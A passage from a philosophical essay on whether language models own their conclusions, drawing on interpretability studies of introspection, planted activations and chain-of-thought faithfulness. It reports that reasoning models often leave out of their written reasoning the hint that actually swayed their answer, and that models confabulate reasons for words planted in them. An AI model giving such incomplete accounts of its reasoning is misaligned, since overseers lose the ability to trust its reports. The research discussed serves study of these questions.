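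The second premise needs more explanation. Intentionality is the property of being about something. If a man thinks there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, he is mistaken. Keshet says that if a thermometer shows 22 degrees and the room is colder, it is malfunctioning rather than mistaken, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. The man's thought has *intrinsic* intentionality because it means something to him. Attributing an action to oneself means taking it as one's own, as people do when they recognise that they have broken a promise.

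Keshet's first definition of free will sounds incompatibilist, since it requires that an agent's actions not be reducible to external causation alone. But in defending the third premise, he explains that free will depends on responding to reasons and owning what one does, not on indeterminism.

Most of Keshet's argument supports the fourth premise. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token, not for saying what is true. He follows John Searle, who argued that manipulating symbols by rules is not enough for understanding, and Stevan Harnad, who asked how symbols could get meaning if only our interpretation connects them to the world. Sampling does not help, because randomness does not make anyone an author. The written steps of a reasoning model do not help either. A model may produce several explanations and select the most common one, but in Keshet's view it does not recognise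 them as competing reasons or endorse one "as its own conclusion".

In an appendix, Keshet considers a compatibilist who says that free will needs only the right kind of cause, such as a mechanism that responds to reasons. He replies that his account is compatible with this view, but that language models do not meet even the compatibilist's standard. He argues that they do not evaluate reasons or recognise them as reasons, and that their behaviour is governed by statistical correlations, not "reasons-responsive control".

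A model can use statistics and still respond to reasons. *Against Coercion* (Sekatskaya, 2026) answers objections of this sort by distinguishing the goal of training from the mechanism that achieves it. Suppose developers train a model to predict the last line of arguments about whales, penguins and other animals. It could memorise common endings, but a model that kept track of which conclusions follow would make better predictions. We could find out which it did by giving it Tom's bad argument with unfamiliar animals. If it rejected the argument for every animal we tried, calling it insensitive to reasons because its calculations are statistical would be as odd as saying the same of the careful juror because her brain runs on electrical signals.

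Keshet can answer that the model's symbols have no meaning for the model itself, so it responds only to patterns that *we* recognise as reasons. The compatibilist reply in the appendix therefore depends on the claim about intrinsic intentionality. List would reject that claim, because he thinks that if we need to attribute beliefs to a system to explain what it does, that is evidence that it really has them. Keshet thinks the need shows only that we find it convenient to model the system that way.

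List and Keshet also disagree about self-attribution, which List's conditions do not include. He thinks a system could have free will without experiencing anything. Keshet wants the system's states to matter from its own point of view, and he notes that there is no evidence that language models have a first-person perspective. They agree about indeterminism, however, and neither would think a model freer because it randomly printed "yes" one time in five.

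In Keshet's example, a model in one conversation produces the claim that people ought to keep promises, and in another a justification for breaking them, with no way to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, but they can notice the conflict and drop one of the claims. A model can often do the same within one conversation if the user points out the conflict, but not across conversations if nothing carries over from one to the next.

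So it matters what we count as the reasoner. If it is the weights, then a model that answers "no" in one window and "yes" in another has contradicted itself. Sekatskaya prefers to count the "virtual instance", the process that runs through a single conversation and carries its beliefs and intentions forward. On that view, the two windows are more like two people who disagree. Something that lasts for one conversation can hardly keep a promise made for next week, so Keshet is right that its commitments would be slight. But a reasoner needs less to reach a conclusion, since Tom could put forward his argument about whales, defend it and withdraw it over a single lunch.

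### Words that the model did not choose

Keshet also claims that language models have no standpoint from which to endorse or disavow what they produce. An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) bears on this claim. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, showed the company's Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Before the model could answer, he wrote a random word, such as "bread", where its answer would go. He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. The models usually replied that it was an accident.

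A model could give this reply by rereading the conversation and working out that "bread" was an unlikely answer. To test this, Lindsey altered the model's activations. He had already recorded them when a prompt asked the model to talk about bread, and subtracted the average for other words to get a list of numbers that roughly represents bread. He then ran the conversation again and added these numbers to the activations while the model was processing the original sentence, before the word "bread" appeared. Now the model often replied that it had meant to say "bread", and made up a reason why the word had come to mind.

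He repeated this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Replies that called the word an accident became significantly less common, but only when he altered layers around the middle of the model. Planting a different word did not have the same effect, so merely disturbing the activations was not enough. Planting the right word *after* the forced answer did not work either. The effects were strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested.

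So when these models report whether they meant a word, the report depends partly on what was happening inside them before the word appeared, which gives it some connection with ownership as source. But Lindsey also got the models to claim words he had chosen, so the report can be wrong about the source. People make similar mistakes. In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people photographs of two faces, asked them to pick the more attractive one, secretly swapped the photographs, and asked them to explain their choice. The participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and many gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

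The mechanism may also be quite simple. Lindsey suggests that part of the model checks whether the word in the answer matches what its earlier activations predicted. A self-service till makes a similar check when it compares the weight in the bag with the items on the bill and calls an assistant if they don't match, but we don't think the till is taking responsibility for the shopping.

In another experiment, Lindsey told a model that he might plant a thought in its activations and asked whether it noticed one. At the best setting, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the planted concept in about 20 per cent of trials, and it never claimed to notice one when he had planted nothing. Researchers have since tried versions of this experiment on other companies' models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found the effect in two versions of the Qwen model and traced a signal that appears in the middle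 layers and weakens before the model produces its output, so models may register more than they report. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that the results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, though some evidence of introspection remained after several controls.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that in Lindsey's experiment "someone altered my activations" was true in exactly the same trials as "something is unusual". They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model toward a concept and nobody altered its activations. Four open-weight models often reported these concepts as planted thoughts, even when the instructions explained the difference. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, but not that someone has interfered with them.

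Their criticism affects the experiment with "bread" less directly. Planting an unrelated word was also unusual there, but it did not make the models claim the forced answer as their own. The criticism does apply to a stronger reading of that result, that the model has a thought about its own intention. Simply checking whether two things match would produce the same replies without any such thought. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, which identified planted answers that went against its usual preferences in only 9 to 35 per cent of cases but never disowned an answer that was its own.

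### Reasons that leave something out

A model could correctly identify an answer as its own and still give the wrong reasons for it. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the answer the hint suggested, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent.

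In the other cases, the model's reasoning led step by step to A without mentioning the professor. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the omissions were not due to brevity. The model resembles the juror who cited the fingerprints but was swayed by her dislike of the defendant's face.

The experiment does not show that written reasoning never affects the answer. A hint lets the model get the suggested answer without the written steps. But a model multiplying two long numbers may need to write down the intermediate results, and then an error in one line will usually make the next one wrong too. Both models also date from early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

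The result doesn't separate language models from people very sharply either. In the 1970s the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position when they explained their choice, and almost all denied that position could have mattered. We still think the shoppers were answerable for what they chose. If a friend pointed out that the stockings were identical, they could admit having no good reason to prefer that pair.

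Anscombe distinguishes asking whether an argument is good from asking what caused someone to accept it. If a model's written steps prove that A is correct, a student who checks them learns why A is correct, whatever part the professor's hint played. But she cannot rely on the steps to learn why the model answered A, because they might have looked much the same if the professor had preferred B. For Hieronymi, the written reasons would be the model's own only if they had settled the question. If the hint settled it, the model can still defend its conclusion, as a barrister can defend a client she privately doubts, but the defence is not its reason for the conclusion.

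### Whether training takes ownership away

A model's conclusions may be its own even though developers shape all of its dispositions by adjusting its weights. The goddess Diana planned Ernie's life as thoroughly, and his judgement about the bridge still seemed to be his own. How training shapes a model, and what it makes the model sensitive to, may matter more than how thoroughly it shapes the model.

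Sekatskaya tries to say which changes leave an agent free. She thinks a free agent needs a stable "personality frame", made up of its basic reasoning capacities, lasting preferences and higher-order goals. On her view, if a future system modified itself in response to experience, the change would be free as long as it came from within and fitted this frame. If developers overwrote its weights without its consent, that would be manipulation, like a neuroscientist interfering with someone's brain. She thinks current models respond to reasons to some extent but don't fully meet her conditions, because they lack the lasting memory and stable character that a frame requires.

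Her account explains why Beth's brainwashing, which changed her standards overnight, seems worse than an ordinary education. But it explains little about how an agent gets its frame in the first place. Before training, a model's weights are random numbers, so it has no values for training to violate. The same adjustment would therefore count as forming an agent early on and as manipulating it later, and it is hard to say when forming becomes manipulating. A similar difficulty arises with children, though they resist their teachers from the start.

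The requirement that changes fit the existing frame also seems to favour stubbornness. A system might distrust weather forecasts, as the woman's father did, and be able to adjust its own weights. If it noticed that forecasts still influenced it a little, it might remove that influence. This change would come from within and fit the system's values, so Sekatskaya should call it free, even though it would make the system worse at finding out whether it rained. If a developer then restored the system's ability to learn from forecasts, Sekatskaya would have to call that manipulation, although it would bring the system closer to freedom in Augustine's sense. It would be better to show the system how often the forecasts had been right and let it change its mind.

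Training may even create what little sense a model has of which words are its own. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured models' uncertainty about the next token as entropy, −Σ p ln p, summed over the probabilities p of all possible tokens. Entropy is about 0.80 for the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and about 0.11 for 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, so a lower figure means the model is more certain of the next token. The researchers had five models answer the same 20 prompts, then had each model process all the answers. Every model's entropy was lowest on its own text.

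The version of Llama 3.1 that had only learned to predict text from many sources showed almost no such difference. The difference appeared after the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, so we cannot say that training took away words that were once the model's own. This is still a thin kind of ownership, since a pianist's fingers also move more surely through a piece she has practised, whether or not she composed it. G. and Lindsey also found that when a model explicitly reports that someone else wrote part of its answer, it uses a different mechanism from the one that makes it surer of its own text.

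Suppose that two companies train models to say whether it rained. One rewards answers that match the weather records, while the other, which sells umbrellas, rewards "yes" whatever the evidence. Both companies control the training equally closely, and both models might print a paragraph of reasons. But only the first model would answer "no" because the street is dry. The second would answer "yes" every morning, and the reasons it printed would have no effect on its answer. Real training often falls between these two cases, because people who rate a model's answers may reward both what is true and what they want to hear.

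In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic hopes that training can be compatible with Claude's choices being its own, and notes that everyone's character comes from somewhere. It wants Claude's actions to be a coherent and rational expression of Claude's character, and one that Claude endorses, so it treats ownership as a matter of endorsement. Anthropic also acknowledges that training on the document influences whether Claude endorses it, so it does not treat that endorsement as strong evidence that the document is right.

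The admission is sensible, because the umbrella company could also train its model to endorse always answering "yes". So we would learn little by asking a model whether its conclusion about the rain is really its own. We would learn more by telling it that the street runs under a railway bridge and seeing whether it still says "no".
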